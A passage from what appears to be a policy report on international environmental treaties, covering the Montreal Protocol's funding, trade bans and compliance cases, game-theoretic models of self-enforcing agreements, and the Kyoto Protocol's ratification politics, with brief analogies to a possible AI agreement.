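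The delay did not persuade India or China to join, because it only postponed the cost and both wanted rich countries to pay it. In June 1990, the parties met in London and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. It covers developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of compliance, such as refitting a refrigerator factory to use a different gas. The United States had opposed providing new money until shortly before the meeting. The parties set the first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if India and China joined. They also gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and wrote into the treaty that those countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received.

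China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. By then staying out had also become costly, because the Protocol restricted trade with non-parties in several stages:

- From 1990, parties could not import CFCs or halons from a non-party.
- From 1993, a developed country that exported them to a non-party had to count the sale as its own consumption. The London amendment replaced this rule with an outright ban on such exports.
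- From 1993, most parties also banned imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

A state could not gain by waiting to join, because it would immediately have to meet the obligations that already applied to countries in its position. A non-party could avoid the import bans only by showing that it was complying with the Protocol.

When the Protocol began, a country outside it could still trade with most of the world. Each new member then left those outside with one fewer supplier and one fewer customer. India had been planning to expand its production of CFCs, but by 1992 it could no longer sell them to most potential buyers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined the same year. The trade ban meant that each state preferred to join once enough others had. Export controls on advanced chips might put similar pressure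 on countries outside an AI agreement.

A trade ban works as a threat only if outsiders believe the members will impose it, even though the members would lose some trade too. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty, made this threat believable. Members that had closed their own CFC plants wanted to prevent this, so they had their own reason to block imports from those countries. The ban may have broken world trade rules against discrimination, but no country had complained by 1999, when Barrett wrote.

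In Barrett's view, the payments mainly shifted the problem of cooperation from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. By July 2007 donors had contributed $2.27 billion. The payments also helped make the trade threat fair. Without them, rich countries would have used the threat to make poor countries pay for a benefit that poor countries valued less.

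India joined in response to both the money and the trade ban, so its decision cannot show which mattered more. China's timing slightly favors the money as the explanation, because China joined a year after the London meeting, before the bans on exports and on finished products had taken effect.

### Catching and correcting breaches

The original Protocol did not specify what would happen to a party that broke it. In 1992 the parties adopted a procedure in which a committee of ten parties reviews each case and recommends to the full meeting how to respond. The parties usually begin with help and a timetable for returning to compliance, then issue a formal caution. As a last resort they can suspend a party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled gases with other parties.

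An early test came in 1995, when Russia warned that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties allowed it to export CFCs only to a few neighboring countries, and foreign donors paid to close its plants, which stopped production by the end of 2000. Barrett stresses an implicit threat of wider trade restrictions. Since the threat and the money again came together, Russia's compliance is poor evidence that either one works alone.

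The parties first suspended a state's trading rights in November 2025. North Korea had exceeded its limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a later group of refrigerants, and had ignored warnings at three previous annual meetings. The parties barred it from trading HCFCs with any of them until it complied. The ban did little harm to the other parties because North Korea's economy is small and was already isolated, so the case does not show that they would impose one on a large economy.

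The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Because the gas breaks down at a known rate, scientists can estimate how much is being emitted from how fast its concentration falls. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which placed the source in the north. Other pollutants that reached a monitoring station in Hawaii along with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia.

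The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and many told its investigators that they were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the location further in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from regions with no monitoring stations close enough to detect it.

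China inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons, to 52,000 tons, roughly the level before the increase. Most of the remaining emissions are leaks from old foam and equipment. The parties never had to impose a penalty. The Chinese government does not seem to have ordered the illegal production, so it could stop the production without reversing its own policy.

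The treaty has no inspectors who can enter a factory. Its parties learned of this breach because independent scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air from another country, and even then about five years passed before anyone published the evidence. The delay did limited damage because ozone loss builds up slowly.

### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to amend the Protocol to cover HFCs and cut them by at least 80 percent over three decades. Developed countries began cutting in 2019. China and most other developing countries had to freeze HFC use in 2024, while India and several other hot countries have until 2028. If every country complies, the amendment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

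The United States passed a law to phase down HFCs before it joined the amendment that requires this. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* recounts that both parties in Congress supported the law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, and that Trump signed it in 2020. His White House had delayed sending the amendment to the Senate, despite pressure from chemical companies and some Republican senators. President Biden sent it, and the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. American companies were already selling alternatives to HFCs, and they knew that parties would have to stop trading HFCs with non-parties in 2033.

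By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Libya and Qatar were among the 22 that had not. Ratification was nearly universal more than six years before the trade ban applies.

Compliance is less certain. HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Atmospheric measurements imply that factories released 9,600 to 13,300 tons more of it in 2023 than reports to the treaty account for, equivalent to 140 to 200 million tons of carbon dioxide. The Protocol's scientific panel traced 30 to 50 percent of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. Chinese delegates replied that they were investigating, and asked why other countries were not doing the same and why the United States had delayed publishing its own data.

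The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions opened around 2015, the year a UN market that paid factories to destroy the gas ended. Barrett had earlier cited an estimate that producers could earn almost twice as much from those payments as from selling the refrigerant they made. If some factories stopped destroying the gas when the payments stopped, that would explain the timing, but the treaty's technical panel calls any such link speculative. Ten years later, the parties still have not found the cause, though they resolved the CFC-11 case much faster.

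### The United States and the Fund since 2025

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on January 27, 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026), and has announced that it will leave the UN climate convention. It remains a party to the Montreal Protocol and its Kigali Amendment.

For a time in 2025, continued American support for the Protocol looked doubtful. Trump asked Congress to cancel money it had already approved for the treaty, and the United States would not confirm that it would attend the next technical meeting, according to E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*. House Republicans then proposed a spending bill that would have ended all American funding for the treaty, although Davidson (2025) wrote in *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs* that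 nobody expected the country to withdraw. American delegates attended the annual meeting that November, where the parties gave the United States a 2026 seat on the Multilateral Fund's executive committee. In July 2026, American delegates argued in Bangkok that the Fund's experts had overestimated what developing countries needed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

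It is harder to establish whether the United States still pays its share. Its seat on the committee and its part in the budget talks show that it wants a say in how the Fund spends money, but they do not prove that it has paid into the Fund since 2025.

The Fund's budget is shrinking. It was a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's experts estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks in Kigali. The parties agreed on $695 million. According to allAfrica, only $360 million of that is new contributions, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

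The United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union all pressed for lower estimates. Donors could argue that the Fund did not need more, since the UNEP Ozone Secretariat confirms that a significant part of the previous budget went unspent. But if the experts' figures are even roughly right, some developing countries will have to pay for part of the transition themselves or fall behind schedule.

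### Why it worked

The Protocol's results are largely undisputed. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the substances that deplete ozone, and scientists expect the layer to recover by 2066. CFCs also warm the climate, and a 2007 study that Barrett cites estimated that the Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. People disagree more about whether other treaties could succeed in the same way.

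Barrett attributes much of the treaty's success to its design: permanent limits on every country, payments to those that could not afford to comply, and a trade ban on those that stayed out. He thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. Yet he concedes in a footnote that conditions were "unusually favourable", because every country stood to lose from ozone depletion and substitutes were fairly cheap.

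The cost figures support that concession. IGSD, a research and advocacy institute, calculates in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) that if all the Fund's spending counted as climate policy, it would have cost less than 10 cents per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. This understates the full cost because it leaves out what companies and consumers in rich countries paid, but few climate policies cost anywhere near so little.

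Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that free riding is the main obstacle to climate agreements. She argues that industries that expect to lose from regulation gain control of politics in their own countries and block it. In her view, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because chemical companies could make money from the change, whereas oil companies have no such prospect. Andersen's recollection weakens this explanation somewhat, since the companies came to support the protocol only after governments had signed it. But they were able to change their position quickly because they had a new product to sell.

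The effect of the trade ban is hard to judge because the parties hardly ever had to use it, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it wasn't needed. The best evidence that it mattered comes from countries such as India. India had plans to make more CFCs, expected less benefit than the rich countries did, and joined as its markets were closing. The EPA's estimates are enough to explain why the United States joined and complied.

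The low cost therefore explains why the rich countries began and why they were willing to pay others. Low cost alone does not explain why India gave up a growing industry, or why production did not move to countries that stayed out. The treaty's design seems to have mattered most in both cases, though these problems were easier to solve than they would be in a treaty whose largest members were themselves reluctant.

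Climate negotiators took the Montreal Protocol as their model. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with targets and dates five years later. But they did not include a ban on trade with countries outside the agreement, or a fund that covered developing countries' costs in exchange for binding cuts.

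## The theory of agreements that no one can enforce, 1990 to 2003

While diplomats were negotiating the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, economists studied how many countries would join a treaty if nothing forced them to join or comply. In their simplest models, two or three did. The ozone treaty already had far more members, and much of the later theory was developed to explain the difference.

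### When a coalition is stable

Economists took the idea of a stable coalition from research on cartels. Companies in a cartel keep prices high by producing less, but a company outside it can charge the high price without limiting its output. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) traces this definition to a 1983 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues.

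Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied this test to pollution treaties. They also required a coalition to be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement. They found that coalitions can pass both tests but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models, one of which had countries interact repeatedly. In both models, agreements achieved little when many countries shared the problem.

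### An example with ten countries

Suppose ten identical countries share the same air. When any country cuts a unit of pollution, every country gains 1. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.

A country acting alone weighs the cost against its own benefit and cuts 1 unit. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member cuts k units. The 10 − k outsiders still cut 1 unit each, which brings total cuts to k² − k + 10. After subtracting its own costs, each country gets:

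- Member: k²/2 − k + 10
- Outsider: k² − k + 9.5

| Members | Total cuts | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 500 |

A member that leaves a coalition of k becomes an outsider facing k − 1 members. It has no reason to leave if:

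k²/2 − k + 10 ≥ (k − 1)² − (k − 1) + 9.5

This simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so no coalition larger than three can last. In a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. If a fourth country joined, its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14.

The coalition of three raises total welfare from 95 to 143. All ten countries together could reach 500, so the agreement achieves 48 of a possible gain of 405, or about 12 percent. Most of that gain goes to the seven outsiders, who gain 6 each, while the members gain 2 each.

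Large coalitions fail because a country saves much more by leaving than it loses. A country that left the coalition of ten would save 49.5 in costs and lose 18 in benefits, 9 from its own smaller cuts and 9 because each of the nine remaining members would cut one unit less.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through the same model and shows that the limit of three members does not depend on how much a cut is worth, how much it costs, or how many countries there are. With a hundred countries, the stable coalition would still have three members and would capture about 0.1 percent of the possible gain. But the limit does depend on the shape of the cost and benefit curves, and Harstad notes that other shapes allow larger coalitions.

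### Paying or penalizing outsiders

The three members could try to pay a fourth country to join. Joining would cost that country 1.5 and gain each member 2.5, so the members could cover its loss by paying 0.5 each. But each member would then get 13.5, and could get 15.5 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if some countries first commit to staying, which is hard for sovereign states to do.

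A penalty on outsiders is more promising. Suppose every outsider loses τ for each member of the coalition, perhaps because each member taxes the outsider's exports. The condition for staying becomes (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 2τ(k − 1), and the largest stable coalition has 3 + 2τ members. A penalty of 1 per member makes a coalition of five stable, and a penalty of 3.5 makes the full coalition of ten stable. With the penalty at 3.5, a country that left the full coalition would get 81.5 minus 31.5 in penalties, or 50, the same as if it had stayed. William Nordhaus's later proposal for a climate club relies on a tariff of this kind.

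The model's most doubtful assumption is that members lose nothing by punishing outsiders. In reality, a tariff raises prices for consumers in the country that imposes it. The model also assumes that outsiders cannot retaliate, that they are all equally exposed to punishment, and that members can inflict enough harm. The total penalty of 31.5 is more than three quarters of what each country gains from full cooperation, which for climate policy could mean very high tariffs.

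If the threat of punishment persuades every country to join, the members never have to carry it out. When a country leaves anyway, the others must decide whether to punish it at their own expense. Leakage gave the ozone treaty's members a reason to do so.

### Least cooperation where it is most needed

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simpler model in which a country either cooperates or does not. In one version, each country that cooperates brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. With 150 countries, the result depends on what cooperating costs:

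| Cost to each country that cooperates | Countries that cooperate | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all 150 cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 | 1,540 | 21,000 |
| 149 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

When cooperating costs each country 10, a group needs at least eleven members for its members to gain. If one of the eleven left, the other ten would no longer gain and would stop cooperating, so nobody leaves. A twelfth country has no reason to join, because it would pay 10 for an extra benefit of 1. When cooperating costs 149, all 150 countries must take part to make it worthwhile, and each then gains only 1.

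Barrett concludes that all countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. He measures cooperation here by how many countries take part and what share of the possible gain they achieve. But in absolute terms, the eleven countries in the first case gain ten times as much as the 150 in the second.

He offers the ozone treaty as an example of full cooperation with small gains, since the industrial countries would have banned CFCs anyway. That weakens the example, because the model assumes that no country would act alone, and a country that would is not in a prisoners' dilemma.

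### Repeated play and renegotiation

These models let countries choose once, whereas real governments deal with one another every year. The folk theorems of game theory show that patient players can sustain full cooperation if they meet indefinitely. Suppose the ten countries agree to cut 10 units each, and to go back to cutting 1 unit forever if anyone cheats. A cheater gets a payoff of 90.5 in the first year instead of 50, and 9.5 every year after. By Harstad's formula, a country does not gain from cheating as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Most governments are probably that patient, so on this reasoning the free-riding problem should disappear.

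Barrett answers that the countries would not carry out the punishment. After a breach, they would each get 9.5 a year if they punished the cheater and 50 if they forgave it and started again. They can always reopen the treaty, so they would forgive the cheater, and a country that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating.

A punishment is believable only if it leaves the punishers at least as well off as forgiving would. Barrett finds that the best candidate is a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheater makes amends by cooperating while the others hold back. Among 150 countries that each face a cost of 10 for cooperating, the others would get 1 each while they punished and 140 each if they forgave at once, so they would forgive. At that cost, punishment is believable only among eleven countries or fewer, the same limit as when countries choose once.

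His proof covers full cooperation among identical countries, and he says little about whether they could sustain less ambitious cooperation. The renegotiation argument is weaker in arms control, where a state usually wants to rearm once its rival has broken a limit, as the United States did after accusing Russia of breaching the INF Treaty.

Economists also disagree about what the remaining members would do if one country left. In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) contrasts the pessimistic thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with an optimistic one, in which all countries can form a stable coalition. In the ten-country example, nobody would leave if a single departure broke up the agreement, because the leaver would get 9.5 instead of 50. But the other nine would have no reason to disband, because they would get 41.5 each by keeping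 the agreement.

A middle position is that countries consider who else would leave if they did. Suppose a country that leaves cannot rejoin. A coalition of four is unstable because one member would leave and the other three would stay. A coalition of five is stable because a member that left would trigger a second departure and end up with a payoff of 15.5 instead of 17.5. Harstad reports that the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. With ten countries, a coalition of eight would achieve 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for a coalition of three. How pessimistic the model's results are therefore depends heavily on how far ahead governments look, which is hard to observe.

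### Contract length and the cost of monitoring

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found another way a coalition could grow. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. A country that expects new talks soon therefore invests less. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement avoids it.

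In their model, the problem helps to keep countries in. If every country expected to join does so, the members sign a long agreement. If one stays out, the others may prefer a short agreement, so that they can bring it into the next one. Every country invests less in the meantime, which also hurts the one that stayed out. The members would be willing to carry out this threat because the short agreement is in their own interest.

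The largest coalition that can hold depends on how steeply the net cost of adding clean energy rises. If countries value the next period at 90 percent of the current one, Harstad's formulas allow a coalition of up to 21 countries when that cost rises as steeply as the loss from using less energy, and up to four when it rises twice as steeply. Members must also think it worth waiting for one more country to join, which is less likely when the coalition is already large. Harstad cites a 2023 paper by Eichner and Kollenbach in which a different order of decisions removes the hold-up problem, and the coalition is small again.

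All of these models assume that members can see who is complying. Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop its members from leaving can also stop them from cheating without further measures, because a cheater does no more harm than a country that leaves. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this holds only if the other members notice the cheating. If they can't detect it, a country can join, cheat and still benefit from everyone else's cuts.

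In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, the members pay an independent body to audit them and fine violators. This makes membership more expensive, so a coalition needs more members before it is worth forming. If monitoring costs each country 3 on top of the 10 it already pays, the smallest worthwhile group grows from eleven to fourteen. If only twelve countries share the problem, no agreement forms. If 150 countries share it, fourteen members achieve a total gain of 1,918 after monitoring costs, compared with 1,540 for eleven members without monitoring, and the increase goes entirely to countries outside the agreement.

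Monitoring costs therefore lead to fewer but larger agreements. Errors by the monitors have the same effect. But the model assumes that countries can coordinate perfectly, and McEvoy and Stranlund concede that a higher minimum number of members could stop an agreement from forming. The monitoring costs in their model are purely financial, as in Gan's model of an AI pause.

### Shallow treaties and high compliance

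The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes were more hopeful. They observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, although few treaties provide for sanctions and states seldom impose them. They argued that states comply because they are expected to follow international law, so sanctions are largely unnecessary.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states might have a good record of compliance because treaties require so little of them. In the passage Barrett quotes, they argue that states avoid deep cooperation because they are unwilling or unable to enforce it. A government that promises only what it would have done anyway has no temptation to cheat. The FAO chapter raises the same doubt about the 1992 conventions on climate and biodiversity, which about 150 countries signed. The conventions might have changed behavior or just put existing policies into words.

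This argument has to be tested by how far each treaty made states depart from their previous plans, not by compliance rates, which both sides expect to be high. The shallow climate convention supports Downs and his colleagues, and so does the Montreal Protocol, which required much more and was backed by a trade ban. The Washington Naval Treaty fits their argument less well. Its members scrapped battleships even though the treaty contained no formal sanction, although each knew that the others could start building again.

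Barrett thinks that both sides overlooked participation. Even if states kept every promise they made, international law would not oblige them to make any. Negotiators may therefore write shallow treaties, expecting deeper ones to lose members whether or not those members would have complied. Free riding then takes the form of a treaty that every state joins but that requires too little.

A shallow treaty with many members can do more good than a deep one with few. In the ten-country example, if all ten agree to cut 3 units each instead of 10, each gets 25.5. A country that left would also get 25.5 if the others kept to an equally modest rule and reduced their cuts to about 2.8 units. Total welfare is 255, which is about 40 percent of the possible gain and more than three times what the ambitious coalition of three achieves. Harstad credits this result to Finus and Maus's 2008 paper, "Modesty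 May Pay". *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that modest cooperation can produce a large coalition, and that it can grow over time.

The weakness is that the members have to keep their targets modest. Once all ten have joined, each would gain from deeper cuts if nobody left, so they will be tempted to raise their targets, and some may then leave. The ozone treaty's parties tightened their limits after states had joined, but they had a trade ban to deter members from leaving.

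### Turning free riding into coordination

Barrett later argued that negotiators should try to change the game, because states struggle to enforce sacrifices on one another but coordinate fairly easily when each wants to do its part as long as the others do. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), summarize the models in his 2016 paper of that name.

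In a model of smallpox eradication, a country that eliminates the disease at home while it persists elsewhere spends more than it gains. If every other country has eliminated smallpox, the last one gains by doing the same, because the disease disappears and every country can stop vaccinating. Both outcomes, smallpox everywhere and smallpox nowhere, are therefore stable. Since every country prefers the second, governments need confidence in one another more than they need penalties.

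A climate catastrophe with a known threshold would work in a similar way. If countries knew exactly how much pollution would trigger it, and each had agreed to a share of the limit, any country that exceeded its share would bring disaster on itself. But if the threshold is uncertain, one country's extra pollution only makes disaster slightly more likely, and countries again gain by free riding. Scientists would have to locate such thresholds very precisely for the threat of catastrophe to deter free riding.

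The ozone treaty's trade ban deliberately created a coordination problem. The ten-country example shows how this works when punishing outsiders also hurts members. If the penalty stays at 3.5 but each member now loses 2 in trade for every outsider, the first countries to join lose a lot of trade and do little harm to those outside. A country therefore gains by joining only if at least five others have already joined. Once five have joined, the coalition grows until it includes all ten countries.

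An entry-into-force threshold is much more useful in a treaty with a trade ban than in one without penalties. If the ban starts only when six countries have ratified, no country risks being bound by it as part of a smaller group. The threshold gets membership past the tipping point, after which the ban gives the remaining countries a reason to join.

The Kyoto Protocol had a threshold but no trade ban. In 1999, Barrett argued that its negotiators should have begun by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce, instead of concentrating on how much each country would cut. He warned that the treaty might never take effect, or might not last if it did.

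## The Kyoto Protocol: binding targets that major emitters refused or left, 1997 to 2012

The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, and did so without the United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases.

The Protocol grew out of a 1995 meeting in Berlin, where the parties to the 1992 climate convention agreed that its voluntary aims were inadequate. In the Berlin Mandate, they decided to negotiate numerical emissions limits for industrialized countries and promised developing countries that the new treaty would add nothing to their obligations.

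### Caps and trading

*The Kyoto Protocol* lists emissions caps for 38 countries and the European Community. Together, the caps were meant to bring industrialized countries' average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012 at least 5 percent below their 1990 level. The European Community had to cut its emissions by 8 percent, the United States by 7, and Japan and Canada by 6. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit up to 8 percent more than it had in 1990.

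Each country's cap gave it a fixed allowance for the whole five-year period, equal to five times the permitted percentage of its base-year emissions (usually those of 1990). Canada, for example, could emit 4.7 times its 1990 total over the period. The allowance covered six gases, weighted by how much they warm the climate, so a country could choose which gases to cut.

A country that expected to exceed its allowance had several options besides cutting emissions at home:

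- It could buy part of another capped country's allowance, which reduced what the seller could emit.
- It could earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries, under a scheme called the Clean Development Mechanism.
- It could share a target with others. The 15 countries then in the European Union did this, which let Portugal increase its emissions by 27 percent while Germany cut by 21 percent.

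Supporters of emissions trading argued that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so countries should make the cheapest cuts first. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) cites a Clinton administration estimate that trading among the industrialized countries would reduce the total cost of meeting the caps by 57 percent.

Credits from developing countries were harder to trust. The seller had no cap, so inspectors had to judge what it would have emitted without the project. The seller and the buyer both gained if they exaggerated the reduction. Most of the early credits came from destroying HFC-23, the refrigerant by-product. Barrett cites a calculation that buyers paid about €4.6 billion more for these credits than it would have cost to destroy the gas directly.

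The caps expired in 2012. New ones required an amendment, which would bind only the countries that accepted it. The parties also could not set a country's cap without its written consent, so they could not tighten the caps by a vote, as the ozone treaty's parties could.

### The American refusal

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised against signing any climate agreement that capped industrialized countries' emissions without scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period", or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States could not ratify the treaty without the Senate's approval.

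American negotiators could not meet the second condition, because the United States had already accepted the Berlin Mandate. The State Department planned to discuss limits for developing countries after Kyoto, which would have been too late for the Senate. Barrett considers whether the senators were bluffing to strengthen the American position in the talks, as Byrd hinted during the debate. But soon after the conference, several senators asked to vote on the treaty so that they could reject it.

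The United States signed the Protocol in November 1998, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, saying he would first need "meaningful participation" from important developing countries.

President Bush ended any prospect of US ratification in March 2001. In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (White House, 2001), he objected that the Protocol exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. Coon (2001), defending the decision for the Heritage Foundation in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, dates the formal announcement to March 28. Bush's reasons were essentially those of the Senate's 1997 resolution, so Al Gore would probably also have failed to get the treaty through the Senate if he had won the 2000 election.

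One estimate that Barrett cites put the treaty's cost to the United States in 2010 at $20 billion, or 0.25 percent of national income, if emissions trading let countries make the cheapest cuts wherever they were. Even without trading, the cost would have been about 1 percent of national income. But most of the benefit would have gone to other countries, whereas phasing out CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone.

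The theory of free riding therefore predicts this refusal, but the refusal also fits the reason American politicians gave, that factories would move to countries without caps. The two explanations differ on whether the Senate would have approved a treaty that capped China, and no such treaty ever came to a vote.

### How Russia gained a veto

The Protocol would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, provided they included industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. These were the shares that mattered most:

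| Country | Share of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 36.1% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% |
| Australia | 2.1% |

Like the consumption test in the ozone treaty, this rule at first gave no country a veto. Countries with up to 45 percent of the emissions could stay out, and the United States had only 36.1 percent. Once it refused, countries with only another 8.9 percent could stay out, and Russia's share was nearly twice that. Australia's refusal in 2002 reduced this margin to 6.8 percent, so Japan could have blocked the treaty as well, but it ratified that June. By 2004 the treaty needed Russia, because the industrialized countries other than Russia, the United States and Australia had only 44.4 percent of the emissions, short of the required 55 percent.

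Russia could meet its target without cutting emissions. Its economy had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level at which its cap was set. Critics called its surplus allowances "hot air", because selling them would let other countries emit more without anyone else emitting less.

Barrett shows the effect of emissions trading using projections for 2000, as if the caps had already applied. The United States could have emitted 4,610 million tons of carbon dioxide and Russia 2,389 million, but Russia was expected to emit only 1,983 million. If the United States had bought Russia's unused allowance, the two countries together could have emitted 406 million tons more than without trading.

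He argues that Russia and other former communist countries received more emission allowances than they needed to make joining worthwhile. But the surplus made the treaty cheaper for the countries expected to buy it, and without it those countries would probably have demanded looser caps of their own.

The American refusal gave Russia a veto but also removed the most likely buyer of its surplus emission allowances. Russia's government was divided, and President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against ratification. But Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization and needed to settle terms with its existing members, which gave the European Union something to offer. Russia and the EU reached a deal in May 2004, and Putin said the EU's flexibility would help speed up ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the Protocol took effect on February 16,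 2005.

The timing and Putin's remark are good evidence of a link between the trade terms and Russia's ratification, although the two sides never published a formal exchange. If the EU did offer the terms in return for ratification, it was making a side payment to a country that would bear almost no cost under the protocol. Russia had bargaining power because it could block the protocol from taking effect, which it could not have done if the United States had joined.

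### Forest credits for Japan and Canada

Growing trees absorb carbon dioxide, and the Protocol let countries subtract some of this absorption from their emissions. The 1997 text covered only new planting and deforestation. It did not settle how much credit a country could claim for managing the forests it already had, and governments were still arguing about this when the United States withdrew its support.

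The dispute peaked at talks in Bonn in July 2001. By then Japan and Canada had great leverage, because if both had followed the United States in rejecting the treaty, it would have lost countries with 47.9 percent of the emissions and could not have taken effect. Barrett writes that both worried about losing industry to countries without caps and made generous forest accounting a condition of ratifying.

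Each country had its own ceiling on credits from forest management. Japan could claim up to 13 million tons of carbon a year (about 48 million tons of carbon dioxide), or nearly 4 percent of its base-year emissions. These credits could cover almost two thirds of its required 6 percent cut. Canada's ceiling of 12 million tons of carbon a year equaled about 7 percent of its base-year emissions, more than its entire required cut.

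Russia asked for more forest credit too. At a meeting in Marrakesh that November, the parties raised its ceiling from about 18 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year, even though Russia already had a large surplus of emission allowances.

The concessions helped to save the treaty, but they did little to help Canada comply after it ratified in December 2002. Canada's forests were at risk from fires and insects, which can release more carbon than the trees absorb, and in 2007 it decided to leave forest management out of its accounts.

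Australia got its concession in Kyoto itself. A rule that mainly benefited Australia let countries whose land clearing had been a net source of emissions in 1990 add those emissions to their baselines. According to the conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, this raised Australia's baseline by nearly 20 percent. The Australian government still refused to ratify. A new government ratified in December 2007, when the country's emissions, including those from land use, were already within its limit.

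### Who was behind in 2005

Barrett compared each country's emissions in 2005, three years before the caps began, with the level it had promised. The figures below leave out land use and forests, and the gap is in percentage points of base-year emissions:

| Country | Cap, compared with base year | Change by 2005 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | +15 | +53.3 | 38.3 |
| Canada | −6 | +25.3 | 31.3 |
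| New Zealand | 0 | +24.7 | 24.7 |
| United States (not a party) | −7 | +16.3 | 23.3 |
| Japan | −6 | +6.9 | 12.9 |
| European Community | −8 | −1.5 | 6.5 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5 | −14.8 | −2.3 |
| Russia | 0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Ukraine | 0 | −54.7 | −54.7 |

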